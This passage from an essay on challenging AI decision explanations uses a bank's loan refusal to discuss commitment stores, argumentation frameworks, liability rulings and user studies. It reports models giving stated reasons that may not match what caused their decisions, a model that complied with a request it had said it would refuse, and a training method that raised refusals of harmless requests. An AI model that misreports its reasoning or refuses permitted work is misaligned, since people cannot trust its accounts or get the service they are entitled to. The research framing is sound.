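| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Most of the models defended themselves well. Overall, 18.2% of the scores were failures, and Claude and Llama accounted for about two thirds of those. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed the remaining cases. GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences as insufficient about as often as Claude did, so Claude's poor result was not just due to how it judged itself.

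The failures mostly came from hedging. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". Only 2.1% of the scores were for contradicting or abandoning the original argument outright. Henselmans and colleagues compare the hedging to the behaviour of Walton and Krabbe's evasive arguer, who backs away from a commitment whenever it gets difficult. But their scoring does not distinguish evasive qualifications from justified ones, and some caution is reasonable in a dilemma with no clear answer. The failure rate may therefore include some honest qualifications and miss some stubborn refusals to qualify.

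They also point out that none of the people affected took part. If Ana objected that her savings reduced the risk, and the system conceded that this weakened its case, she could accept that and the two could move towards agreement. The same reply might lower a model's score in this test.

#### When the justification uses a different argument

The justification used a different argument pattern from the reasoning in 20.5% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. The most common pattern in both was to argue that an action serves a goal that some value supports. But arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to about 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding" and suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for readers.

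Critical questioning would be weaker if a model justified its verdict with a different argument pattern from the one it reasoned with, because each pattern has its own questions. Suppose a model weighs loyalty against honesty but justifies its verdict by predicting who will get hurt. The user will then be prompted to ask how likely the harm is, and the model could answer well without ever defending how it weighed the two values.

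The size of the mismatch is uncertain. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only provider-generated summaries of the reasoning, which may be inaccurate. Llama often left out the marker separating its reasoning from its answer, so the software treated its whole first reply as reasoning. Mistral has no separate reasoning channel and wrote out its steps on request. The four models whose own reasoning text was available (Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) changed pattern in 21% to 23% of the dilemmas.

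Even that figure may be too high. Claude alone classified the patterns, and the study does not report how consistently it did so. An argument that an action protects someone's welfare could count as an argument from values or from consequences. If Claude would sometimes label the same text differently, some of the apparent changes are classification errors.

The comparison also doesn't test what caused the verdicts, because neither of the two texts it compares is known to be a true account of how the model decided. A model could give the same false reason in both, or express one real consideration in two different patterns.

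The models' reasoning was slightly easier to defend than their justifications, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification.

Henselmans and colleagues take the strong defences as evidence against the view that models merely imitate moral reasoning and would fail under questioning. But a model that gave a good argument and a false account of its own decision would also do well under this questioning. GPT-5.4 had the fewest failures, and OpenAI encrypts its reasoning, so outsiders can't compare that reasoning with the reasons the model defends.

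### One record, many sessions

A commitment store is useful only if the speaker it belongs to is still there when someone consults it. Suppose Ana asks the bank's chat system for an explanation on Monday, and it cites her 8 months in the job. On Tuesday she opens a new session, and it cites her debts. If each session has its own store, the two answers don't count as a contradiction. If two human employees had given her those answers, both would have spoken for the bank, and she could hold the bank to both answers.

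Continuity can fail even within a session, because a model usually can't see its earlier reasoning in the conversation history. So when Ana asks "why?", the model may have to reconstruct its reasons from its visible answer, much as another reader would. For the same reason, Henselmans and colleagues had to insert the reasoning texts back into the conversation before the models could defend them.

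Promises have a similar problem. *Empty Commitments (2026)* examines AI agents that promise things they can't do where they are deployed. If the bank's chat system tells Ana that it will reconsider her application in four months, it may have no memory of her by then and no way to reopen the file. Researchers on software agents first took commitment to mean that an agent persists in its own intentions, and later treated it as a relation between agents. They also came to distinguish what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to, and in Ana's case the bank could keep the promise even though the chat system can't.

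The bank should therefore keep one store for Ana's case across all sessions and all versions of the model. If Tuesday's answer conflicted with Monday's, she could then quote Monday's and ask which is correct. The conflict would show that at least one answer was wrong or incomplete, without anyone having to rerun the model. Matching answers would be much weaker evidence that the stated reason was the real one, because the system can repeat the same false reason every time.

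### Can a language model be committed to anything?

Some philosophers doubt that a language model can make assertions at all, in which case it would have nothing to put in a commitment store. Williams and Bayne (2024) set out both sides in *Chatting with Bots*. In favour, they note that giving information is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and people criticise them for false statements but not for fiction. When challenged, a chatbot often defends or retracts its claim, as people expect a human speaker to do.

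The objections concern what a speaker needs in order to assert something, which may be understanding, beliefs and intentions, or the ability to keep track of what the listener thinks. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't understand other minds because doing so requires causal understanding, and the models can't learn or understand causal relations.

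Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, object on different grounds. They argue that the people an asserter talks to must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain it, listeners must be able to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must respond to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some language models may meet the first two conditions, since people can learn how reliable a model is and training on human ratings changes how it behaves. But Butlin and Viebahn think that nothing is bad for current models, because they have no interests. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors. It responds to criticism but still doesn't assert that the room is warm.

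Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Testimony Gap*, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, making a claim means taking responsibility for it and for what follows from it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, hasn't grasped the claim. Brandom also describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can use the squawk as evidence, like a reading from a measuring instrument, but the parrot is not answerable for it. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI outputs.

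Others question whether assertion has to be so demanding. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, suggests developing a less human-centred notion of assertion that could fit AI systems. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out such a notion nor shown that it would improve on existing ones. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) proposes the term "quasi-assertion" for speech without full beliefs or intentions. It points out that the conceptual objections alone don't show that such speech would be an inhuman form of communication.

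Williams and Bayne propose a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day makes one too, doing something like asserting without all the abilities of an adult speaker. Chatbots have different strengths and weaknesses from toddlers. They may partly understand their words and have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs.

The dialogue rules can apply even if much of this dispute is unresolved, because a commitment store records statements, not beliefs. The objection about sanctions is more serious. Krabbe's small penalty for retraction deters only a speaker who has something to lose, so if nothing is bad for a model, the penalty has to fall on someone else.

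### Does the bank hold the commitment?

The organisation that deploys the system is the obvious candidate to be held responsible for what the system says. Williams and Bayne trace this view to Philip Nickel, who compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, even though the girl makes it. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department stands behind the fines, so they count as its own statements.

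Williams and Bayne think this works poorly for general-purpose chatbots, because no person has decided on or endorsed most of what they produce. The bank's case is closer to the traffic fines, because the bank chose the system, uses it to decide its own loans, and sends the explanations in its own name.

They also raise a problem from Butlin and Viebahn that applies even there. Someone who reads out a script passes on another person's assertion. A representative who chooses the words asserts what the principal thinks, and needs the abilities of an ordinary speaker. The line on Ana's screen might count as a script if the bank had approved the wording in advance. A language model that answers her follow-up questions is more like the representative, because nobody at the bank sees its answers before she does.

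In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the company often can't take over the commitment. In Löhr's example, a future version of Amazon's Alexa, which keeps learning from its owner, promises to buy a new product when it comes out but doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program works properly but can't find out why Alexa failed to buy the product. Löhr adds that a promise or an assertion creates an obligation to a particular listener. The owner feels let down by Alexa, and a claim against Amazon for a defective product would be a different kind of complaint. Löhr's preferred solution is to broaden the idea of responsibility so that it can apply to some chatbots.

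The argument is weaker for a bank than for a personal companion, because Ana's complaint is about the bank's own decision and her relationship is with the bank. But Löhr does identify a difficulty with the causal claim. The bank can use its own policy and repayment records to defend its claims about the output and the support for it. It can also accept responsibility for the causal claim, but it can't defend that claim without tests on the model.

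Sparrow and Flenady say that a person must vouch for an AI system before its output can serve as a reason for anyone's beliefs. If someone disputes the output, "the machine said so" is only an excuse. Whoever vouched for the system has to give reasons for trusting it, but they don't have to explain fully how it works. A good record of past performance may be enough.

The bank would need a separate record for each kind of claim. If applicants the model rates as risky usually do miss repayments, the bank has grounds to trust the decisions, but that doesn't show whether the explanations are true. To vouch for the explanations, the bank would have to compare a sample of them with the results of rerunning the model.

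Courts have begun to hold companies to what their AI systems say. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) discusses a Canadian case in which a passenger relied on wrong fare information from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries, which had linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. The question is still open in the United States, where Google failed in July to get a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend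 Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

These cases support holding the bank responsible for its system's explanations. But they involve facts about fares, publishers and a public figure that outsiders can check. Ana can't check what happened inside the bank's model, so making the bank responsible for the causal claim does not yet give her a way to show that it is false.

### The comparison with human judges

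The best defence of the dialogue rules is that people already rely on public reasons without knowing what caused a decision. A judge may feel irritated by a lawyer or impressed by a witness's manner and not realise that this affected the verdict, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different lawyer to check. But the judge publishes reasons, the losing side can attack them, and a higher court can overturn the decision if the reasons are unsound.

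Published reasons also constrain later decisions. According to Sparrow and Flenady, Brandom's favourite model of commitment is the judge in a common-law system, where earlier rulings help to make the law. A judge who departs from precedent has to justify this to future judges, who may otherwise reject the decision as illegitimate. The judge is therefore answerable for the reasons in the ruling, whatever else the judge was thinking.

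A bank that had to defend its reasons in this way would treat Ana better, even if nobody knew how its model worked. It would have to correct a clerk's typing error and take her savings into account. If it could not find a good reason for refusing her, it would have to withdraw the refusal. Even if its model relied on postcodes, the bank could then turn down only those applicants it had some other defensible reason to refuse.

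This defence covers the output and support claims but not the causal claim, because a well-argued ruling doesn't prove why the judge decided that way. Often the actual reason doesn't matter, but if the judge took a bribe, the losing side has a serious complaint however good the written reasons are.

The bank could have a similar problem without any dishonesty. Suppose it refuses people from Ana's district who have been in their jobs for 8 months, but lends to similar people elsewhere. A short time in a job may be an acceptable reason for each refusal, and every applicant who challenges it may lose. The unfairness is that the bank applies the reason selectively, which an applicant who sees only their own case can't detect.

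The comparison with judges also assumes that a stated reason affects later decisions. A judge who has published a rule is expected to follow it. The reason shown on Ana's screen does not change the model, which may approve the next applicant who has also been in a job for 8 months but has a different postcode. To gain the benefits of precedent, the bank would have to compare later decisions with the reasons it has already given. If it lent to Ana's colleague after the same 8 months, it would have to justify the difference or reopen Ana's case.

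## Can a system be built whose defended reasons are the ones it uses?

Ana's bank uses a model to make decisions and a separate step to explain them, and nothing ties the explanation to the decision. Designers have tried three ways to connect the two. They can restrict a system to answering questions from a set of written arguments, have it compute its decisions from the arguments it shows, or train a language model until its descriptions of itself predict what it does.

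### Answering from a stock of arguments

*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) combines explanation and argument in one protocol, EQR. Questioners can ask and object with the same small set of moves, without switching to a separate examination as they would in Bex and Walton's system.

| Move | When a player may use it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| state | The player is not yet committed to the statement | The player is committed to it |
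| ask | The player is not committed to the point in question | The other player must answer or admit to not knowing |
| deny | The other player is committed to the point | The player is committed to denying it |
| concede | The other player has attacked, asked or answered | The player accepts the point or admits to not knowing |
| reject | The other player has attacked or answered | The two have reached a disagreement |

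Further moves let players enter, leave and pass the turn.

The explainer opens with an explanation and carries the burden of proof. The questioner must reply by asking about the explanation or denying it. After that, each turn by the explainer must leave the opening explanation defended, and each turn by the questioner must leave it under attack. The questioner may not repeat an argument the explainer has already defeated, or the dialogue might never end.

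The dialogue stops when one player has no question, denial or statement left to make. That player must concede or reject the other's last move and then leave. Conceding loses the dialogue, and rejecting makes it a draw. In one example, the explainer predicts rain because Channel 717 forecast it. The questioner calls the channel unreliable, especially for weather forecasts. If the explainer concedes this, the questioner wins.

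Castagna and colleagues connect these results to admissibility, a standard test for sets of arguments. A set is admissible if none of its members attack one another and the set answers every attack from outside. Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws a finished dialogue exactly when the opening explanation belongs to an admissible set.

This is easy to satisfy. Suppose the stock contains one argument that Ana's short time in her job makes the refusal right and another that her savings make it wrong, and the two attack each other. Each is admissible on its own, so the bank can get at least a draw, but so could someone defending the opposite view. As with Black and Hunter's inquiry, the proof doesn't guarantee that the stock is true, so the false claim about what caused the refusal could be admissible too.

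According to a second theorem, any explanation that wins has four virtues, including exhaustivity and the transfer of understanding. Part of this is true by assumption. The explanation counts as exhaustive because the explainer answered everything the questioner raised, so it would count as exhaustive for Ana even if she never thought to ask about her postcode. Understanding counts as transferred because the players agreed on their terms beforehand. Castagna and colleagues leave tests with users to later work.

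An EQR dialogue therefore lets Ana challenge both the output and the support claims, but it establishes the causal claim only if the system also used the arguments in the stock to make the decision. If the bank added the protocol to its existing model, it would defend the same false reason in a more disciplined way.

The medical chatbot in *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what Ana needs. It was built for CONSULT, a system that helps patients with long-term conditions manage their own care. CONSULT turns health records, sensor readings and clinical guidelines into logical rules. A solver works out which arguments survive attack, and templates put those into English.

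Each recommendation follows the same argument pattern. Given the patient's condition, acting on an expert's opinion should produce a result that promotes some value, such as the patient's wellbeing. The pattern has ten critical questions, including whether the expert is trustworthy and whether other experts' opinions could achieve the same result. In the example, Frida is pregnant and has a fever and headache from COVID-19. The bot recommends paracetamol on the authority of NICE, a British body that issues clinical guidelines. Frida asks why the bot relied on NICE, why that field of medicine is relevant and whether she could take something else. The bot replies that paracetamol is the most suitable because she is pregnant.

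The bot asks Frida for the context of her question, then picks the stored explanation that best matches her words. The explanations come from the arguments that the solver accepted, and no learned model rewrites them. They therefore reliably give the reasons the solver used, though the word matching can still pick the wrong explanation.

This design limits the bot's scope, because people have to write the medical knowledge into rules and the bot can use only explanations prepared before the conversation began. It has no commitment store, so it may not follow a reference to something said earlier. Frida can question the recommendation, but her objections cannot change it.

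### Letting the arguments decide

Argumentative language models let objections change the result. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from them. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work in medicine. A physician might add that the patient has a condition that makes the recommended drug unsafe. The software would recompute the strength of every argument, which could reverse the recommendation.

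Such a weighted argument graph is formally called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It consists of a set of arguments, the attack and support relations between them, and a base score for each argument, which is a number from 0 to 1 giving the argument's weight before anything else affects it.

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a strength formula called DF-QuAD. If an argument's attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined attack is

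a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

The combined support, s, comes from the supporters in the same way, and either number is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. An argument with base score b then has the strength

b − b(a − s) if a is greater than s

b + (1 − b)(s − a) otherwise

Attacks pull the strength towards 0 and support pulls it towards 1.

Suppose Ana's bank used such a graph and would lend to her if the argument for lending had a final score above 0.5. Two arguments attack it: she has been in her job for less than 12 months, and she is still paying for a car. A third argument, that her savings would cover the loan twice, supports it. Ana objects that she only moved from one branch of her company to another, so her 8 months in the job understate how settled she is. Her objection has a base score of 0.5 and attacks the argument about her job.

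| | Before Ana's objection | After Ana's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from her time in the job | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Attack from the car payments | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Combined attack | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 |
| Support from her savings | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strength of lending (base score 0.5) | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58 |
| Decision | Refuse | Lend |

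Ana has shown only that the bank's rule about 12 months should count for less in her case, not that the rule is wrong, but that is enough to reverse the refusal. The bank can't accept her objection and keep the refusal, because the decision is whatever the formula gives.

### One correction for many cases

In the earlier argumentative language models, a correction affects only the case in which someone makes it. Dejl and colleagues designed their system, ArgEval, so that a correction carries over to later cases. They call this global contestability.

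The test of ArgEval covered treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read extracts from four clinical guidelines, listed the possible treatments and wrote a general graph of arguments for each one. It also gave each argument a condition for when it applies, such as the patient's age. For each new patient, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from a description. The software then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and applies the formula to the rest.

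The test covered nine treatments and 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped write and review the rules that gave the correct labels. A score matched the label "recommended" if it was between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" if between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" if between 0 and 0.5.

| Method | Labels matched with gpt-oss-20b | Labels matched with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| The language model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
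| The language model writes a new graph for each patient (4 versions) | 84.3% to 86.8% | 82.2% to 86.2% |
| ArgEval (8 versions) | 44.3% to 84.9% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval did slightly better than either language model alone, so computing decisions from arguments doesn't have to make them less accurate. The worst versions were far less accurate, and a bank would need a good set of test cases to tell whether its own version was accurate. Accuracy was particularly low, at 44% to 77%, when the language model also set the base score of the treatment itself. ArgEval was much cheaper to run, because the language model did most of its work only once.

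The label test is lenient because the ranges for "recommended" and "not recommended" meet at 0.5. If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. Dejl and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked the treatments. ArgEval scored between 0.85 and 0.98 out of 1 on this measure, and the language models alone scored about 0.95.

To test global contestability, the researchers took a version that matched 80.1% of the labels and corrected its advice for one patient. This version had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too highly. They slightly changed the base scores of the arguments about the radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery. It then matched 87.8% of the labels across all patients.

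The researchers knew the right answers and had deliberately picked a version with room for improvement. The result shows that a good correction can spread to other cases, but a bad one would spread just as easily. If Ana's bank accepted that a move between branches is not a new job, everyone who had made such a move would benefit. Someone at the bank should check an objection like hers before it changes decisions about other people.

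### Who sets the weights?

Dejl and colleagues call the graph an inherently faithful explanation. This is true of the calculation, since the displayed arguments and scores determine the result. But a language model wrote the arguments, set their base scores, formulated the conditions and extracted the patient's facts, and nobody can read off why it produced what it did.

In the worked example, Ana's objection reversed the refusal because it had a base score of 0.5. Any base score above about 0.17 would have been enough. If the language model had given it 0.1, the final score for lending would have been 0.48 and the bank would still have refused her. The graph would show her the 0.1 but not the reason for it.

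Ana's postcode could also influence the scores, because a language model that writes a new graph for each applicant reads the whole application first. It might give "less than 12 months in the job" a score of 0.6 for Ana and 0.3 for someone in a richer district, and each graph would look reasonable by itself.

ArgEval offers better protection because it fixes the arguments and scores before it processes any application. Ana and the colleague who started in the same week would get the same score for the same 8 months. Her postcode could affect the result only through a written condition, which people can inspect, or through a mistake in extracting her facts, which she can check for by comparing the extracted facts with her application form. The corrected case involved such a mistake, because the language model had failed to infer that the position of the patient's tumour ruled out surgery.

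With these graphs, Ana can reliably challenge the causal claim only as far down as the weights. She can also challenge the support claim more precisely, because each argument is a separate statement with its own score. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to the passage it came from, so that a user could check whether a lending policy contains the rule the language model took from it.

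### Reading reasons off a simpler model

The bank could also make its decisions with a statistical model simple enough for people to read. Berman uses an imaginary bank to show why naming a true cause is not enough to explain a decision. This bank adds up the digits of each applicant's annual income and grants a loan if the total is even. Sam earns 31,000 euros, so the digits add up to 4 and Sam gets the loan. The bank truthfully explains that it based the decision on Sam's income, but Sam will probably conclude that the income was high enough, when its size played no part in the decision.

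Berman therefore looks for explanations from which hearers will fill in the right unstated rule. The method uses generalised linear models, which predict an outcome Y from facts X₁ to Xₘ:

E[Y | X] = g⁻¹(β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ)

The model learns the coefficients β from past cases. The function g⁻¹ converts the sum into a prediction, such as a probability, and a higher sum always gives a higher prediction. Each fact has its own term, so raising a fact's value always moves the prediction in the same direction, whatever the other facts are. Relative to a reference case R, such as an average patient, fact i contributes βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ) to the sum.

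Suppose the system predicts that back surgery will probably go well and cites the patient's "relatively mild back pain". The hearer will infer two things, and Berman proves that both must be true:

- The patient has less pain than the average patient. The system uses the word "mild" only when Xᵢ is below Rᵢ.
- The model treats less pain as a good sign. The system cites a fact in favour only when βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ) is positive. Since Xᵢ − Rᵢ is negative here, βᵢ must be negative too.

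There is no such guarantee for an opaque model, which may count mild pain in favour of one patient and against another.

The stated reason still depends on whom the person is compared with. A pain score of 4 out of 10 is mild compared with an average patient's 6 but severe compared with an ideal candidate's 1. Ana's 8 months would seem long compared with someone who started work last week, so she should be able to ask whom the bank compared her with.

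Berman also distinguishes between what the model has learned and what is true of patients. If severe pain and long-lasting pain usually occur together, and both make success less likely, a linear model may still learn a positive coefficient for long-lasting pain. The model would then associate long-lasting pain with success, even though patients who have it do not do better. So the explanations use the wording "the model associates". Ana could accept a causal claim worded this way and still challenge the support claim with repayment figures.

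An earlier prototype, which Berman describes in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, does this in conversation. The chatbot guesses from someone's taste in music whether they are introverted. When a user asks why, it cites a fact, such as a liking for high-energy music. If the user still doesn't understand, it gives the general rule the model has learned. GPT-4 interprets the user's questions, but fixed templates produce the answers, so GPT-4 can't make up a reason.

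### A test with surgeons

Berman applied the newer method to a tool that Swedish spine clinics use to predict the results of surgery. The tool's predictions are only moderately accurate. When one patient was later satisfied and another was not, the models gave the satisfied patient the higher probability of satisfaction 65% to 69% of the time, depending on the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. We can't tell from these figures how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model, because a more complex one might do no better with the same information.

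Four orthopaedic surgeons, including one collaborating on the research, tried a prototype. One surgeon wrote an explanation for an imaginary patient with a 76% chance of being satisfied, which was below average, citing the patient's long-standing back pain, other illnesses and age. These reasons were consistent with how the model had reached its prediction. Another surgeon asked whether the effect of age was really a curve rather than a straight line. The data contained a slight curve, with satisfaction highest at about age 35.

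The question about age challenged the support claim, and the surgeon could raise it because the tool had revealed the rule it used. The trial was too small to show how often doctors would notice such things, and it did not measure whether the explanations improved their decisions.

A linear model would let Ana challenge both the causal and the support claim, but the guarantee has limits. It covers quantities, such as months in a job, but not categories, such as a postcode. The model could show that her postcode counted against her without showing what about the postcode mattered. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the stated reason was the main one. If her 8 months had counted slightly against her, the bank could cite them alone and still satisfy the guarantee. The surgical tool reduces this risk by showing up to three factors on each side, in order of importance, with more on request.

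### Training a model to describe itself

Some decisions depend on free text, or on combinations of facts that a linear model can't represent. Developers can keep a language model for these decisions and train it to explain its reasoning more accurately.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning factors that changed its answer and for leaving out those that did not. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. The explanation should mention the secrecy if adding that word changed the answer, and omit it otherwise.

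They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and measured the correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on kinds of question not included in the training. If half of the factors had changed the answer and the explanations had mentioned half of them, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that about one explanation in six either mentioned a factor that had not changed the answer or omitted one that had.

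Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added phrase had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at identifying this influence, with a correlation of over 0.66, but still struggled to mention the phrases in their explanations.

Training models to disclose one kind of influence also did little to help them disclose another. Llama models trained to disclose the influence of random words got somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction. A bank could train its model with reruns of past applications, but it could not assume that training on employment and debts would make the model disclose the effect of a postcode.

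In *Self-CTRL* (2026), Pres, Ruis and colleagues train models on general descriptions of their own behaviour. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B stated that it would refuse requests involving discrimination, then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. They ask the model for a rule and, separately, for a response to a request that the rule covers. Other software scores whether the two agree. Developers can use the score to change the rules, the responses or both.

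An experiment with coins provided an exact standard of accuracy. The model learned to imitate the flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, and then had to state those probabilities. For coins left out of the consistency training, the fit between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Giving the model the correct probabilities for the other coins instead worked about equally well (0.62).

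Pres and colleagues then trained Llama to describe which requests it would refuse. They tested each description by having a second language model read it and write requests that Llama should refuse if the description was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before the training and 92% after it had learned to give better descriptions. On the measure of predictive value that Mayne and colleagues used, the descriptions rose from −9%, which is worse than no description, to 81%.

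When the training changed the responses to fit the rules, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The rules became no better at predicting behaviour on the same measure (−29%). Training the rules and responses together gave intermediate results. The predictive value was 66%, 3.5% of harmful requests succeeded, and the model refused 7% of harmless ones.

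When a system's behaviour is changed to fit the rule, a published reason affects later decisions, as the comparison with judges required. A bank could publish its lending criteria and train its model to follow them, which would make the reasons it gave true more often. The bank would still have to watch for a loss of accuracy. Pres and colleagues warn that the method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

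Training for consistency can also make explanations vaguer. Without precautions, models tended to settle on principles like "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. A bank's model could similarly learn to explain its decisions as responsible lending. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and used judges with conflicting ethical views, who would probably disagree about how to apply a vague rule. The training also needs examples on both sides of a rule, and Qwen3 8B refused so rarely that its rules could hardly be tested. Rare behaviour may never come up in training.

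Both methods aim to make causal claims true more often, but neither lets Ana check the claim about her own case. As with other prediction tests, a rule can score well and still identify the wrong fact. Even if five out of six of the bank's explanations were right, she would need a rerun to find out whether hers was.

### A choice for Ana's bank

A loan form has few entries and most of them are numbers, so a linear model is a realistic option for the bank. Its developers would see the coefficients for postcodes before the bank refused anyone, and would have to defend them or take them out. But a linear model can only use the facts it was built for. The form has no box for a move between branches, so even if Ana proved her objection, the model's prediction would stay the same.

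An argument graph can include that objection, but somebody has to decide how much it weighs. If lending staff set the weights, the bank could give Ana the reasons for them, which it can't do when a language model sets them. Staff could set weights for a few dozen arguments about loans, but this would be much harder in a field like cancer treatment, where ArgEval's language model found 179 possible treatments in the guidelines before the researchers cut the list to nine.

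## Do users challenge explanations, and does it help them decide?

Most experiments on this question put people in the position of a loan officer rather than an applicant like Ana. A participant looks at a case, gets advice from an AI system and makes the final decision. The researchers measure how often people decide correctly and how often they follow the system when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance.

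A fixed explanation may do little to improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, they got 48.8% right but were more confident.

### Asking a loan model for its reasons

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether conversation helps users decide, using a task like those at Ana's bank. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was correct for seven of the ten.

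One group got no explanation of the predictions. Another had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including one that ranked the facts by influence and one that reran the model on an edited application. Three more groups used the same tools through a chatbot. One of these groups chose from a fixed menu of questions, one had a menu that steered people towards the facts they had relied on themselves, and one talked freely with an agent built on GPT-4.

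| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the model's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time spent (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the 70% they would have scored by always following the model. Explanations of every kind made people more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. The effect was strongest with the GPT-4 chatbot, whose users were also the worst at identifying which facts most influenced the model. He et al. suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the model better than they did. They added the GPT-4 group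 as a follow-up, so comparisons between it and the other groups are less reliable.

The groups with a dashboard or a menu-based chatbot scored higher than the group without explanations on only one of three trust measures, which covered how understandable and predictable the system seemed. On that measure, conversation had no clear advantage over the dashboard.

Participants could ask the chatbots about a prediction, but their objections could not change it. In Walton and Krabbe's terms, these were information-seeking dialogues, so the study does not show what happens when the system has to defend its advice or withdraw it.

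### Arguing with a system that can revise its advice

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a persuasion dialogue in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*. Their 153 participants, all admitted to US graduate programmes, predicted whether applicants would get in. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, then saw the model's prediction and the weight it gave each fact, such as grades or country. A third group first gave each fact their own weight, then discussed where their weights differed from the model's with a chatbot that could revise the model's weights. The four cases were deliberately hard, and the model predicted half of them correctly.

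| | Fixed explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong decisions when the model was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong decisions when the model was right | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median time per decision (seconds) | 33 | 236 |

Discussion reduced over-reliance without making people significantly more likely to reject good advice. But it did not make them significantly more accurate than people working alone. People in the discussion group spent seven times as long on each decision as the group with fixed explanations and had to weigh every fact before they saw the model's assessment, so the extra thought may have helped as much as the chance to object.

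Fifteen of the 48 people in the discussion group noticed that the model favoured American applicants over Asian ones. This resembles the bank's use of Ana's postcode, except that the participants could see on the screen how much weight the model gave to an applicant's country.

The chatbot did not follow the rule of defending a claim or withdrawing it. After an objection, it moved the model's weight for a fact part of the way towards the user's:

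new weight = [(1 − U) × model's weight + S × user's weight] / (1 − U + S)

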